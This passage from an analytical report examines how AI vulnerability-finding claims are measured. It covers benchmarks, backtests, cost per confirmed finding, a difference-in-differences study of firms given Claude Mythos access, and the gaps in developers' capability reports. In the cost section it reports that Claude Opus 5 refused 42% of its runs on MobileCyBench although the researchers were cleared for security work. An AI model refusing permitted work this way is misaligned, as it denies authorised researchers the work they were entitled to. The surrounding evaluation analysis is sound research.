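But each model again received the files containing the flaw, typically about 900 lines. With background notes on the code, the models produced about 2.2 different reports per set of files over four passes. Curl's 178,000 lines would make about 195 such sets. If the rest of the code produced reports at the same rate, somebody would have to check about 430 reports to find a handful of real flaws. The benchmark shows that cheap models can recognise many serious flaws when they are given the right code, but not that they would find them in a whole program with a tolerable amount of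 checking. It also includes no frontier model for comparison.

Aisle also tested static analysers on the benchmark. Vlcek reports in *Attackers Are Using AI to Find Vulnerabilities in Your Code*, on Aisle's website, that the best of them, Snyk Code, found 12.1% of the flaws, against 68% for the best language model. The 12.1% may be an average of several runs, since 12.1% of 95 flaws is 11.5, which is not a whole number.

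The choice of flaws also favours the AI system, because an AI analyser had found all of them. In projects such as curl, the maintainers had used static analysers for years and fixed what those tools reported. Vlcek himself cites a 2022 study by Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner in which static analysers found between 20% and 53% of real vulnerabilities. A fair comparison would also include flaws that static analysers found first and count how many of those the AI system missed.

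### Backtests and training data

In a backtest, an AI system searches an old version of a program, and researchers compare its findings with the vulnerabilities people later reported in that version. Suppose people reported 40 vulnerabilities in the 2022 version of a library over the next three years. An AI system searches that version for a day and reports 60 flaws, 25 of which are among those 40. The system has found more than 60% of them in a day. The other 35 reports may be mistakes or flaws nobody else has noticed, so someone still has to check them.

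The method's main defect is that the model may have seen the answers in training, which is why Anthropic did not rely on its test with old Firefox vulnerabilities. Even training on the corrected source code could be enough, because the model could then recognize the errors in the old code. HoF-Bench has the same problem because its vulnerabilities were public before the test, and Simecek and colleagues say they can't rule out prior exposure.

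Data leakage could greatly inflate AI models' scores. *DRISHTI* (Ramachandran, Csikor and Divakaran, 2026) cites a study in which leading models' scores at spotting vulnerable code fell from 68% to 3% after researchers removed mislabelled examples and leaked training data. Because the researchers made both corrections together, the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from leakage.

One remedy is to use only flaws that became public after the model's training data ends. This used to leave very few flaws, but curl alone now publishes dozens a year. However, people using AI found most of the recent ones. A backtest on 2026 flaws can therefore show whether a new model matches such users, but it no longer gives a human baseline.

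Researchers can also test the model on both the vulnerable and the fixed code. A model that reports the same flaw in both is probably relying on memorized information or guessing from the type of code. The cleanest approach is to search current code, seal a dated list of the flaws found, and wait to see what other people report. This takes months or years, and the model's developer must withhold the findings from the maintainers during that time, which is hard to justify for a serious flaw.

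The AI Cyber Challenge avoided leaked answers by planting new flaws, modelled on old ones. That creates a different problem.

### Why planted and known flaws give no discovery rate

Contest organisers decide how many flaws to plant and how hard to make them. In the AI Cyber Challenge, they put flaws that fuzzers could find into three of the C programs because they wanted to test patching and the sorting of duplicates there. The same systems would have detected a smaller share of harder flaws. Lbath and colleagues therefore class results on planted flaws as benchmark evidence, separate from results on real software.

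Scores on artificial flaws can also greatly overstate how well a tool finds real ones. Vlcek reports that the static analysers scored near 95% on synthetic tests but found 20% to 53% of real vulnerabilities.

Known flaws are real, but a set of them includes only flaws that somebody has already found. If a system finds 68% of them, its share of all the flaws in the program is still unknown, because no one knows how many others there are. The percentage also doesn't measure how many new flaws the system finds per month. Both kinds of test are good for comparing two tools on the same targets. Measuring a discovery rate requires running the tools on real code and having somebody confirm what they find.

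### Making the effort equal

Ten hours of work by an AI system and ten hours by a person are not directly comparable, because the system can run several models in parallel. ARTEMIS had about three working at once on average, and up to eight. Some tools also don't benefit from extra time. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes on the university network, while people kept finding vulnerabilities throughout their time.

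Cost is usually a fairer measure. ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour with GPT-5 and $59 in a better version that used several models, while Lin and colleagues put a professional at about $60. In their abstract, they compare the $18 with the $60, but the $18 version came seventh. The $59 version, which beat nine of the ten professionals, cost about as much per hour as they did. $5,000 would buy about 83 hours of a professional's time, 85 hours of the better version or 275 hours of the cheaper one. Nobody has tested whether the cheaper version would keep finding flaws for that long.

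On some targets, access to source code raises AI agents' success rate only slightly but helps them find more varied vulnerabilities. In *MOBILECYBENCH*, Andy Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents two hours per attempt to attack 13 Android apps, with and without the source. An attack succeeded if automatic checks found that it had broken one of the app's security rules. The agents succeeded in 28.8% of cases without the source and 32.8% with it, while the number of different vulnerabilities they found rose from 12 to 17. A comparison in which only the AI has the source would still be unfair.

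Prior knowledge of the project is the hardest factor to equalise between people and AI systems. A maintainer who has worked on a library for ten years knows where the fragile code is, and a model's training data may include the library's entire public history. A study can at least test both newcomers and experienced contributors and report their results separately.

### What a human baseline should report

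*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, but its requirements for human baselines also suit bug finding. A report should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the evaluators recruited them. It should give the participants' results and the resources they could use, and explain any differences between their test and the AI's. A report with no human baseline should say why and offer another point of reference.

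The ARTEMIS study meets most of these requirements. It describes how participants were recruited, gives every participant's results and discloses that the top professional started early. XBOW's account meets almost none of them, because it compares its system with people on a leaderboard whose hours and methods are unknown. The AI Cyber Challenge had no human baseline, though the fuzzing runs later provided another point of comparison. HoF-Bench, MobileCyBench and Anthropic's crash test on OSS-Fuzz projects compare AI models only with each other.

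### Cost per confirmed finding

The price of running a model leaves out two large costs: runs that fail, and people's time spent checking reports. A fuller measure is:

cost per confirmed finding = (all runs, including failures + review of all reports) / confirmed findings

The ARTEMIS results allow a rough cost comparison. The ten professionals had 69 valid findings from 71 reports. In the table, their time is priced at $60 an hour for ten hours, and the ARTEMIS figures use each version's hourly cost. Elastic, a software company that runs a bug bounty, says a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes reviewing a typical report, so I assumed a review cost of $75 per report, or 45 minutes at $100 an hour. For the last row, I also assumed one failed run, at full cost, for every ARTEMIS run that worked.

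| Costs included | Professionals | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | ARTEMIS, several models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | $87 | $30 | $66 |
| Search and review | $164 | $168 | $157 |
| Search, review and failed runs | $164 | $198 | $223 |

Counting only search costs, the cheaper version of ARTEMIS is almost three times as economical as a professional. The cost of reviewing its reports cancels that advantage, because nearly half of them were wrong and each wrong report took as long to check as a correct one. The human column already includes the cost of unproductive searches, since it counts all ten people, even those with only three valid findings.

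Other reasonable assumptions would change the order. The professionals actually received $2,000 each, which raises their cost to $367 per finding with review. A researcher also watched the agents at all times to prevent damage. Ten hours of supervision at $60 an hour would add $100 per finding for the GPT-5 version and $67 for the other.

Failed runs cost money, and some runs fail because the model refuses the task. In the MobileCyBench tests, Claude Opus 5 refused in 42% of its runs, even though Anthropic had cleared the researchers for security work. A developer that reports only the cost of its successful run leaves out what the failed runs cost.

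When models are cheap, reviewing their reports can cost far more than the search itself. The three-model mix in HoF-Bench cost less than a dollar per rediscovered flaw. The benchmark's models produced three to four reports for each flaw they rediscovered, so checking the reports at $75 each would cost roughly $225 to $300 per flaw. Halving the number of wrong reports would save around $100 per flaw, compared with about 50 cents from halving the price of the model.

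## Project Glasswing as a natural experiment

Project Glasswing allows a comparison of whole companies over half a year, while direct tests such as the ARTEMIS study cover a handful of people and a few days of work. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's terms barred Chinese firms from the model throughout. This created a natural experiment, in which events outside researchers' control determined which firms had access. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) used this difference in access to estimate how many more vulnerabilities the firms with access disclosed.

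### Difference-in-differences

Comparing a firm's vulnerability counts before and after it gets an AI system gives a rate ratio, but anything else that changed in the same months also affects that ratio. Difference-in-differences uses a second group that didn't get the system to estimate how much the count would have changed anyway.

| Vulnerabilities published per month | Before | After | Growth factor |
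|---|---|---|---|
| Company with the tool | 40 | 100 | 2.5 |
| Company without it | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Expected for the first company without the tool | 40 | 60 | 1.5 |

The second company grew by half. If the first would otherwise have grown in the same proportion, its counterfactual baseline is 60 a month. The excess is then 40 a month, and the rate ratio is 100 / 60, or 1.67, rather than the 2.5 given by a before-and-after comparison.

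The method assumes that the two companies' counts would have moved together if the first company hadn't had the tool. Nobody can observe what that company would have published without it, but researchers can check whether the counts moved together in earlier months. If they did, that makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove it.

Logarithms turn growth factors into differences: log 2.5 − log 1.5 = 0.51, and e^0.51 = 1.67. Economists report the 0.51 as "log points".

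### Data and main estimate

Mosk counts 13 Glasswing firms, made up of 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The launch partners were Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. In September 2025, seven months before the launch, Anthropic had extended its ban to all companies with majority Chinese ownership.

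The data include all 176,384 CVE records published from January 2024 to October 2026, plus 720 entries that appear only in China's national database. Mosk assigns each flaw to the firm whose product it affects. The US government's database also lists the operating systems on which a faulty application runs, so without a correction, a flaw in Chrome would count against Microsoft and Apple as well as Google. The correction removed 3,036 records from Microsoft's total.

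The main analysis uses each firm's monthly count from October 2025 to September 2026:

log(1 + N_it) = α_i + δ_t + β × Glasswing_i × Post_t + ε_it

N_it is the number of vulnerabilities published in month t for firm i's products. α_i accounts for each firm's usual level, and δ_t accounts for anything that raised or lowered all firms' counts in month t. Glasswing_i × Post_t equals 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has access and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra growth in Glasswing firms' counts relative to other firms. The last term is unexplained variation. Adding 1 to the count keeps months with no vulnerabilities in the sample, since zero has no logarithm.

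The estimate of β is 0.784, and e^0.784 is 2.19, so the Glasswing firms disclosed about 120% more vulnerabilities than they would have if they had followed the Chinese firms' trend. They had averaged 29 a month each, so the excess is about 36 per firm per month, or roughly 470 a month for the whole group.

The Glasswing firms' raw average rose much more, from 29 to 116 a month, while the Chinese total rose only 23%. Dividing the first growth factor by the second gives a rate ratio of 3.2. The two results differ because the regression weights every firm equally, and a few very large firms grew fastest. When Mosk used a Poisson model, which gives large firms more weight, the ratio was 3.1. The 120% figure therefore describes a typical Glasswing firm, while the group's total roughly tripled relative to the Chinese firms' total.

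The average also covers very different histories.

| Vulnerabilities per month | Group | Jan 2024–Mar 2026 | Apr–May 2026 | Jun–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Glasswing | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Google | Glasswing | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Apple | Glasswing | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Linux Foundation | Glasswing | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Tenda | Chinese | 42 | 49 | 30 |
| Huawei | Chinese | 19 | 16 | 12 |
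| Adobe | Other | 64 | 53 | 144 |
| Oracle | Other | 28 | 67 | 719 |

Google supplied about 60% of the Glasswing firms' increase in April and May. The estimate without Google is still 0.691, or about 100%, so the result doesn't depend on that one firm. Oracle had the steepest rise in the table but wasn't a named launch partner. It may have received access in June, when Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations without naming them, or used other tools.

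### The months before the launch

If the Glasswing firms had already been pulling away from the Chinese firms, that trend would wrongly appear in the regression as an effect of Mythos. Mosk checks this with an event study, which estimates the gap between the groups in each month relative to the gap in February 2026. Three to six months before access, the gap ranged from −0.48 to 0.03 log points and never differed significantly from zero. The gap was 0.36 in the month before the official launch, when many partners were already using Mythos. It was 0.24 and 0.52 in the first two months of access, and between 0.48 and 1.06 after that.

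As a placebo test, Mosk repeated the calculation as if the launch had taken place in April 2025, when nothing happened, and got −0.034, or no effect. Another version allows the Glasswing firms their own steady trend since January 2024. They had been growing 1.8% a month faster than the Chinese firms, and this adjustment lowers the estimate only to 0.687.

These checks can't detect another factor that helped the Glasswing firms in the same spring. One candidate is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released to the public on 5 February 2026 and which Chinese firms could not use either. When Mosk adds a separate term for Opus 4.6, the Mythos estimate falls to 0.486, or 63%, and the Opus estimate is 0.452, or 57%. This probably overstates the effect of Opus, because its term also includes the rise in March, when partners already had Mythos. In the Poisson model, the Opus term is small and the Mythos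 estimate barely changes. Still, part of the 120% may reflect access to Anthropic's models in general, not only to Mythos.

### What each comparison group stands for

Mosk also compares the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Adobe, Intel, Oracle and several banks. The comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have gained access in June.

| Comparison group | AI tools available to it | Months after launch | Estimate | Increase |
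|---|---|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 | April to September | 0.784 | about 120% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | Public American models such as GPT-5.5 | April and May | 0.339 | about 40% |

The Chinese comparison shows what Mythos, and everything that came with it, added to the models available in China, while the other comparison shows what it added to the best models on general sale. On ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, Mythos scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. Skill at writing exploits is only a rough guide to skill at finding flaws, but one would expect a smaller advantage over firms with better tools.

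The shorter window may explain more of the difference than the tools do. The event study's gap against the Chinese firms averaged only 0.38 in the first two months of access, close to the 0.339 for the other group, and the large increases came in the summer. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the event study uses February as its baseline and the main estimate uses the whole period before access.

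The 40% estimate is also uncertain. Its standard error is 0.199, so the 95% interval runs from a slight decrease to a doubling. The estimate could be too low because some of the 26 may have been among the more than 40 unnamed organisations that Anthropic gave Mythos to at the launch, though none of those organisations could have been Chinese.

Neither comparison estimates how much AI increases discovery relative to a world without it. Every large software maker in 2026 had some capable model, and outside researchers could use public models, including Chinese ones, to search anyone's products. If AI had doubled discovery everywhere, δ_t would absorb the doubling and β would show only the additional gain at the Glasswing firms. A developer therefore can't cite the 120% as the amount by which AI outperforms human searchers.

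### Types of flaws

Mosk ran the same regression for each type of flaw. AI systems find memory errors most easily, because a crash confirms them with almost no extra work. If Mythos had found little else, the rise would have been concentrated in memory errors.

| Type of vulnerability | Estimate | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 0.642 | 90% |
| All other types | 0.768 | 115% |
| Flaws that an automatic test can confirm | 0.825 | 128% |
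| Flaws that no automatic test can confirm | 0.720 | 105% |
| High impact | 0.919 | 151% |
| Remotely exploitable without a login | 0.747 | 111% |
| Present in many releases | 0.580 | 79% |

Every type rose substantially, but the standard errors are all about 0.2, so the order of the rows means little. Even flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, roughly doubled, and finding those requires understanding what the software is supposed to do. "High impact" flaws, those above the median for potential damage, also rose sharply, so the firms probably weren't padding their counts with trivial bugs.

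### New finds or an old backlog

Mosk tests whether the Glasswing firms were publishing flaws they had known about for months by measuring the time between when an issuer reserves a CVE identifier and when it publishes the record. If the firms were releasing a backlog, the added disclosures would have identifiers reserved long before publication. Disclosures published within 90 days of reservation rose sharply, while those that had waited longer hardly changed (0.063 log points). The median wait at the Glasswing firms fell from 75 days to 22.

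That rules out a backlog of old reserved identifiers, but not a backlog of known bugs that have no identifiers yet. A vendor can track such bugs for years and reserve identifiers only when the fixes are ready, which would make the bugs look newly discovered.

Data on who found the flaws is better evidence. Most CVE records don't list a finder, so Mosk added credits from vendors' advisories, bug bounty programmes and code changes, which raised the share with a known finder to 73%. In an average month before access, a Glasswing firm published about 4 vulnerabilities that its own staff had found. After access, it published 32, an eightfold rise. At Google, for example, outsiders reported only about 50 of the more than 400 flaws fixed in one Chrome release, according to SecurityWeek.

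The eightfold figure is a before-and-after ratio of averages, without a comparison group, and a few large firms dominate it. In the regression, which weights every firm equally, internal finds rose 78% relative to those at the Chinese firms. Internal finds are also the count most sensitive to changes in publishing habits.

Internal teams account for only about a third of the rise in disclosures. Reports by outsiders tripled, from 18 to 54 a month per firm, and account for about 42% of the rise. The remainder comes from disclosures with no known finder. Some outsiders worked for Anthropic or another Glasswing firm and so may have had Mythos. But people with no stated employer, who had only public tools, also tripled their finds and account for a quarter of the total rise. The main estimate therefore includes many flaws that Mythos didn't find. The comparison with Chinese products would remove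 these flaws only if outside reports had surged as much there, but independent researchers' credits for those products rose only from 113 to 142 a month.

### What happened to outside researchers

To see how established researchers responded, Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who were credited with finding at least one vulnerability in 2024 and did not work for a Glasswing firm. He measured what share of each researcher's 2024 finds was in Glasswing firms' code, then tracked their credits from January 2025 to September 2026.

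After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing code was credited with 57% fewer flaws there, relative to one who had never worked on it. The same researcher was credited with about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other non-Chinese vendors, and was just as likely to be credited with at least one flaw in a given month. Mosk concludes that outside researchers moved away from code where they had to compete with Mythos, but did not leave the market. However, credits don't measure effort, and a researcher who searched Glasswing code as hard as before would also have lost credits if the vendor's own team had found each flaw a week earlier. The rise in credits for other vendors' code is therefore better evidence that researchers moved than the fall in credits for Glasswing code.

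The fall is small in absolute terms. For the 981 researchers who had done most of their 2024 work on Glasswing code, it comes to about one fewer find there per researcher every two years, or roughly 40 fewer a month in total. Over the same period, outside reports to the 13 firms grew by about 470 a month, mostly from people with no credits in 2024. The number of Glasswing flaws with at least one finder credited in 2024 also roughly doubled, so the 57% is a loss relative to other researchers, not a collapse in what experienced people found.

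Part of the decline may also have begun earlier, since the exposed researchers' Glasswing finds were already falling slowly during 2025. This may be because researchers selected for a productive year tend to find fewer vulnerabilities later.

This displacement complicates any human baseline measured after AI tools come into use. In a hypothetical example, outsiders find 20 flaws a month in a product until its maker starts scanning it with AI. The next month, the AI finds 40 and the outsiders find 10.

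| Baseline for the AI's 40 finds | Human finds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| People in the same month | 10 | 4 |
| People before the AI search | 20 | 2 |

The first ratio is twice as high only because the AI search led people to stop looking or found the flaws before they could. The AI found 40 flaws, but the product's total rose from 20 to 50, so the excess is 30.

Using another product for the baseline doesn't fully solve the problem, because some of the displaced researchers will now be searching that product. This effect is small in the Glasswing data, where the same 981 researchers would have added only about 30 finds a month across all other non-Chinese vendors. Newcomers matter more, since many of them probably use AI, and a count of finds by "outside researchers" in late 2026 includes bugs their AI models found. A count of what people find unaided has to come from before the tools spread,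 or from people who agree to work without them.

### Exploitation

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. The number of flaws exploited within three months of publication did not change noticeably, at about 6.5 a month, so the share fell because the total grew. Attackers weren't using most of the additional flaws, so few would have come to light through detected attacks. Mosk treats the decline as suggestive because, with only 13 Glasswing firms, the standard errors may overstate its precision. Exploitation is also rare, so the counts can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change.

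### How well the design holds up

Anthropic picked makers of software that everyone else depends on, rather than a random sample of firms. These companies also have some of the largest security teams in the world, so they were well placed to benefit from any new tool. The placebo test shows that they weren't already pulling ahead of other firms a year earlier, when the tools were much weaker, but not how they would have done in 2026 with public models alone.

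Several participants had strong AI systems of their own. Google has been building AI agents for vulnerability research since 2023, according to TweakTown. Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a search for Chrome bugs that combines open-weight and proprietary models. Microsoft (2026) credited many of its May fixes to AI work that included its own multi-model scanning system, and some to outside researchers working with AI. The study can't separate the effects of these systems from those of Mythos.

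Ordinary standard errors can also be too small when the group with access has only 13 firms. Mosk therefore estimates the effect separately for each Glasswing firm and tests the average of the 13 results. The 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 1.23 log points, an increase of about 40% to 240%. The intervals from nearly all the other methods he tries also exclude zero, though one runs from −0.20 to 1.08. An increase is well supported, but the intervals are too wide to establish its size.

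The Chinese firms are a poor match because most are very small, and 240 of them together published 34 vulnerabilities a month. If a firm with one flaw every seven months doubles its discoveries, log(1 + N) rises by only about 0.1, compared with almost 0.7 for a large firm. In the main regression, these firms therefore serve more as a flat baseline than as a measure of proportional growth. Restricting the group to 27 well-known Chinese technology firms lowers the estimate to about 90%. The Poisson model, which doesn't have this problem, gives a larger effect than the main regression, so the small firms do not seem to have produced the result.

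Chinese law could be a more serious problem. Since 2021, it has required vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and barred them from sharing details with most foreign organisations. If officials had started holding back flaws after Anthropic announced Mythos, the Chinese count would have dropped and the estimate would be too high. Mosk finds no sign of this. Chinese vendors' own records rose from 46 to 62 a month, and independent issuers, which don't need a vendor's consent, published about the same share as before (63%, then 61%). This check would miss flaws that never reached a public database.

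The monthly pattern is less reliable than the average. VulDB, which issues many of the identifiers for Chinese products, published 172 of them in April, 85 in May, 34 in June and 18 in July. Some of the apparent growth in the Glasswing effect over those months may therefore come from VulDB's workload. Over the full six months, VulDB's average was close to its earlier level.

Access also came with management attention and usage credits, of which Anthropic offered up to $100 million. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) argues that a sharp rise in spending could explain much of the spike, since earlier models might have found the same flaws if somebody had paid for a comparable search. Epoch AI considers it unclear how much better Mythos is at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget. Mosk has no data on hours, staff or computing, so his estimate covers the combined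 effect of the model, the credits and management attention. That is useful to a firm deciding whether to join such a programme, but it isn't a matched-effort baseline for the model.

Faster release schedules probably matter less. Chrome moved to a two-week cycle in 2026, and an Ivanti executive quoted by Krebs on Security (2026) said other major software makers were also releasing patches more often. Shortening a cycle from four weeks to two brings each fix forward by about a week on average. That can raise the count once, by roughly a week's worth of fixes, but can't keep it doubled for six months.

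### Disclosures and discoveries

Mosk can count only what firms publish. Within weeks of the launch, Anthropic's partners had disclosed far fewer serious flaws than they had found, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes checking, disclosing and patching as the new limit on progress. If so, 470 extra disclosures a month is a lower bound on the extra discoveries. However, the count would overstate extra discoveries if a vendor started publishing flaws it used to fix silently.

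Slow fixing does not seem to have distorted the published counts much. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, records when it sent each report and when the fix appeared. Glasswing firms became no slower at fixing these flaws, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Lbath and colleagues found that the programme's median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026.

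A direct count gives a much lower figure than Mosk's estimate, which implies about 2,800 extra disclosures in six months. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck found the programme had led to only 217 fixed vulnerabilities after seven months. Garrity can probably count only fixes that somebody has publicly linked to Glasswing, and a company that scans its own code has little reason to name the model it used. Mosk's figure includes those unlabelled finds, but it also includes the effects of any other differences between Glasswing firms and other firms in 2026.

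### Other evidence of the same kind

Nobody appears to have published a critique or replication of Mosk's paper, which came out in November 2026. No other study of AI bug-finding seems to use firms without access in this way. Epoch AI reports that serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The 21 include both Glasswing firms and others, such as Adobe and SAP, and there is no comparison group, so the increases reflect everything that changed that spring.

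The study by Lbath and colleagues separates vendors from third parties, which allows a crude difference-in-differences comparison. Vendors' and projects' records for their own software grew 2.8-fold, while third parties' records grew 1.6-fold, so the growth factor for vendors and projects was 75% higher. That falls between Mosk's two estimates but supports them only loosely, because both studies use the same CVE records, many of the vendors never had Mythos, and many of the third parties also used AI.

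## How a capability report can include a baseline

Mosk had to estimate the effect of Mythos from public records because outsiders can't see how much searching the Glasswing firms did. AI developers know which programs they themselves searched, how many runs they paid for and how many findings proved valid. They could publish a baseline alongside the number of findings, but so far they have published only parts of one.

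### What current reports state

In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. They gave the model the latest version of each project and ordinary tools such as debuggers and fuzzers, with no special instructions. They focused on memory errors, which are easy to confirm. Claude removed duplicates, and Anthropic's researchers validated each flaw, later with help from outside researchers.

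The report of 500 flaws describes three of them but doesn't name the other projects or give the number of runs, the cost or the number of candidates that failed validation. It mentions that fuzzers had spent millions of CPU-hours on some of the code, but gives no past discovery rate. The total is hard to interpret without a list of targets, because 500 flaws in 20 projects would be a very different result from 500 in 2,000.

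Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview gives more detail about effort. Carlini and colleagues report that about a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but they warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed. They compare Mythos with earlier Claude models, but not with people or fuzzers.

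When Google announced the first real-world flaw found by its Big Sleep agent, it included a comparison arm, a second search for the same flaw by other means. The flaw was a memory error in the database engine SQLite (Google Project Zero, 2024). Google's researchers then fuzzed SQLite for 150 CPU-hours without finding it, SecurityWeek reported. At five cents per core-hour, that much fuzzing would cost about $7.50. The agent had also started from a recently patched bug and looked for similar ones, a hint the fuzzer couldn't use. According to SC Media, the researchers thought the available harnesses were probably part of the reason the fuzzer failed.

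A deeper problem is that the fuzzer was tested only on a flaw the AI had already found. The fuzzer could at best match the AI, because the comparison excluded any flaw that the fuzzer could find and the AI had missed.

Google later announced 20 more Big Sleep finds and withheld the details until maintainers had fixed them, according to Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source*. Lbath and colleagues report that by October 2026, maintainers had fixed 82 of the agent's 87 reports, or 94%. For Google's Project Zero researchers from 2019 to 2021, before they had such tools, the fix rate was 93%. This is a rare human baseline, but it measures the quality of the reports, not how many flaws the agent or the researchers could find.

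Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) gives a past rate for Chrome. It states that Chrome 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined, which means average fixes per release rose at least 11.5-fold. But Google doesn't separate the bugs its AI found from those outsiders reported, and by March outsiders and others had already sent more reports than in all of 2025.

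In its Patch the Planet programme, OpenAI pairs its models with engineers from Trail of Bits. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports "hundreds" of security issues across 19 projects and names nine of the participants. The engineers checked every finding before a maintainer saw it. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues in the first week. By November, according to Trail of Bits, the programme covered 72 codebases, and maintainers had accepted patches for 472 of 2,055 reported issues.

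One maintainer says the team found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, although the code had been audited the year before and others had scanned it many times with AI. That is decent evidence that the team found vulnerabilities earlier searches had missed, although Trail of Bits chose which testimonials to print. It doesn't show what the model contributed, because skilled engineers worked alongside it. OpenAI's main comparison with unaided work is Trail of Bits' estimate that building a fuzzing setup, which took less than a day, would normally take several weeks. To measure the model's contribution, some of the engineers would have to search similar code without it.

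System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, rely heavily on benchmarks. The benchmarks use known or planted flaws, so they don't measure a discovery rate. Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on the benchmarks Anthropic used, which is one reason the company turned to testing whether it could find unknown flaws in real software.

| Claim | Targets listed | Effort | Confirmed share | Past rate | Comparison arm |
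|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "More than 500", Opus 4.6 | Three examples | No | No count of rejected candidates | No | No |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Some | Cost for OpenBSD and FFmpeg | Severity check on 198 reports | No | Earlier Claude models |
| Glasswing open-source scan | After disclosure | No | 90.6% of 1,752 (May) | No | No |
| Big Sleep, SQLite | Yes | For the fuzzer only | One flaw, fixed | No | 150 CPU-hours of fuzzing |
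| Chrome 149 and 150 | Yes | No | Counts fixes only | Yes | No |
| Patch the Planet | Nine of 19 at launch | About an engineer-week per project | 23% patched by November | No | No |
| Opus 4.6 on Firefox | Yes | Two weeks, nearly 6,000 files | 22 of 112 reports | Yes | No |
| System-card benchmarks | Yes | Varies | Automatic scoring | No | Usually earlier models |

No report in the table includes every item. The Firefox report by Ben Asher and colleagues comes closest, and the past rate it gives is a comparison with a whole year of fixes ("almost a fifth").

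### What the Glasswing percentages cover

Besides giving companies access to Mythos, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By 22 May 2026, the scans had found 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities, and the model rated 6,202 of them High or Critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had assessed 1,752 of those rated High or Critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and High or Critical.

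The 90.6% therefore doesn't measure accuracy on the other 16,817 candidates, which the model rated Medium or Low. Anthropic accounts for this when it projects nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities, which is 62.4% of 6,202. The projection also assumes that the assessed findings were typical, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose them. If the firms began with the clearest cases, a smaller share of the rest will turn out to be serious.

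Anthropic (2026) gives newer totals on its disclosure dashboard, as of 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported without outside review | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

"Valid" here includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Both kinds are real, but those already reported add nothing to excess discoveries. Anthropic calls patches a more reliable but slower measure. By May, it had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 97 (6%), according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) copied in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November, the share was 12%. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed 25% of the findings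 a firm had reviewed and 5% of those Anthropic sent directly. Some of that gap probably reflects severity and age, since the firms prioritized the most serious findings.

The model's severity ratings were less reliable than its judgments of validity. In April, outside reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, and Anthropic extrapolated from this to thousands of serious flaws. In the larger May sample, only 69% of the valid findings kept a High or Critical rating. Maintainers were stricter still. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that of the findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% High or Critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

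Garrity also doubts the validity rate, because Anthropic's public ledger listed more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202). This is weak evidence because, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains, an entry also counts as withdrawn when somebody edits its details and it gets a new identifier. A correction on the same page is more relevant. The November totals for reported findings were lower than October's, partly because many findings turned out to be duplicates of each other.

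Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by May, and several told the company that their rate of finding bugs had risen more than tenfold. Anthropic doesn't give the counts or periods needed to check this ratio. The only comparison with people comes from Cloudflare, which found 2,000 bugs and considers the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic gives neither false-positive rate.

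### Thresholds in safety frameworks

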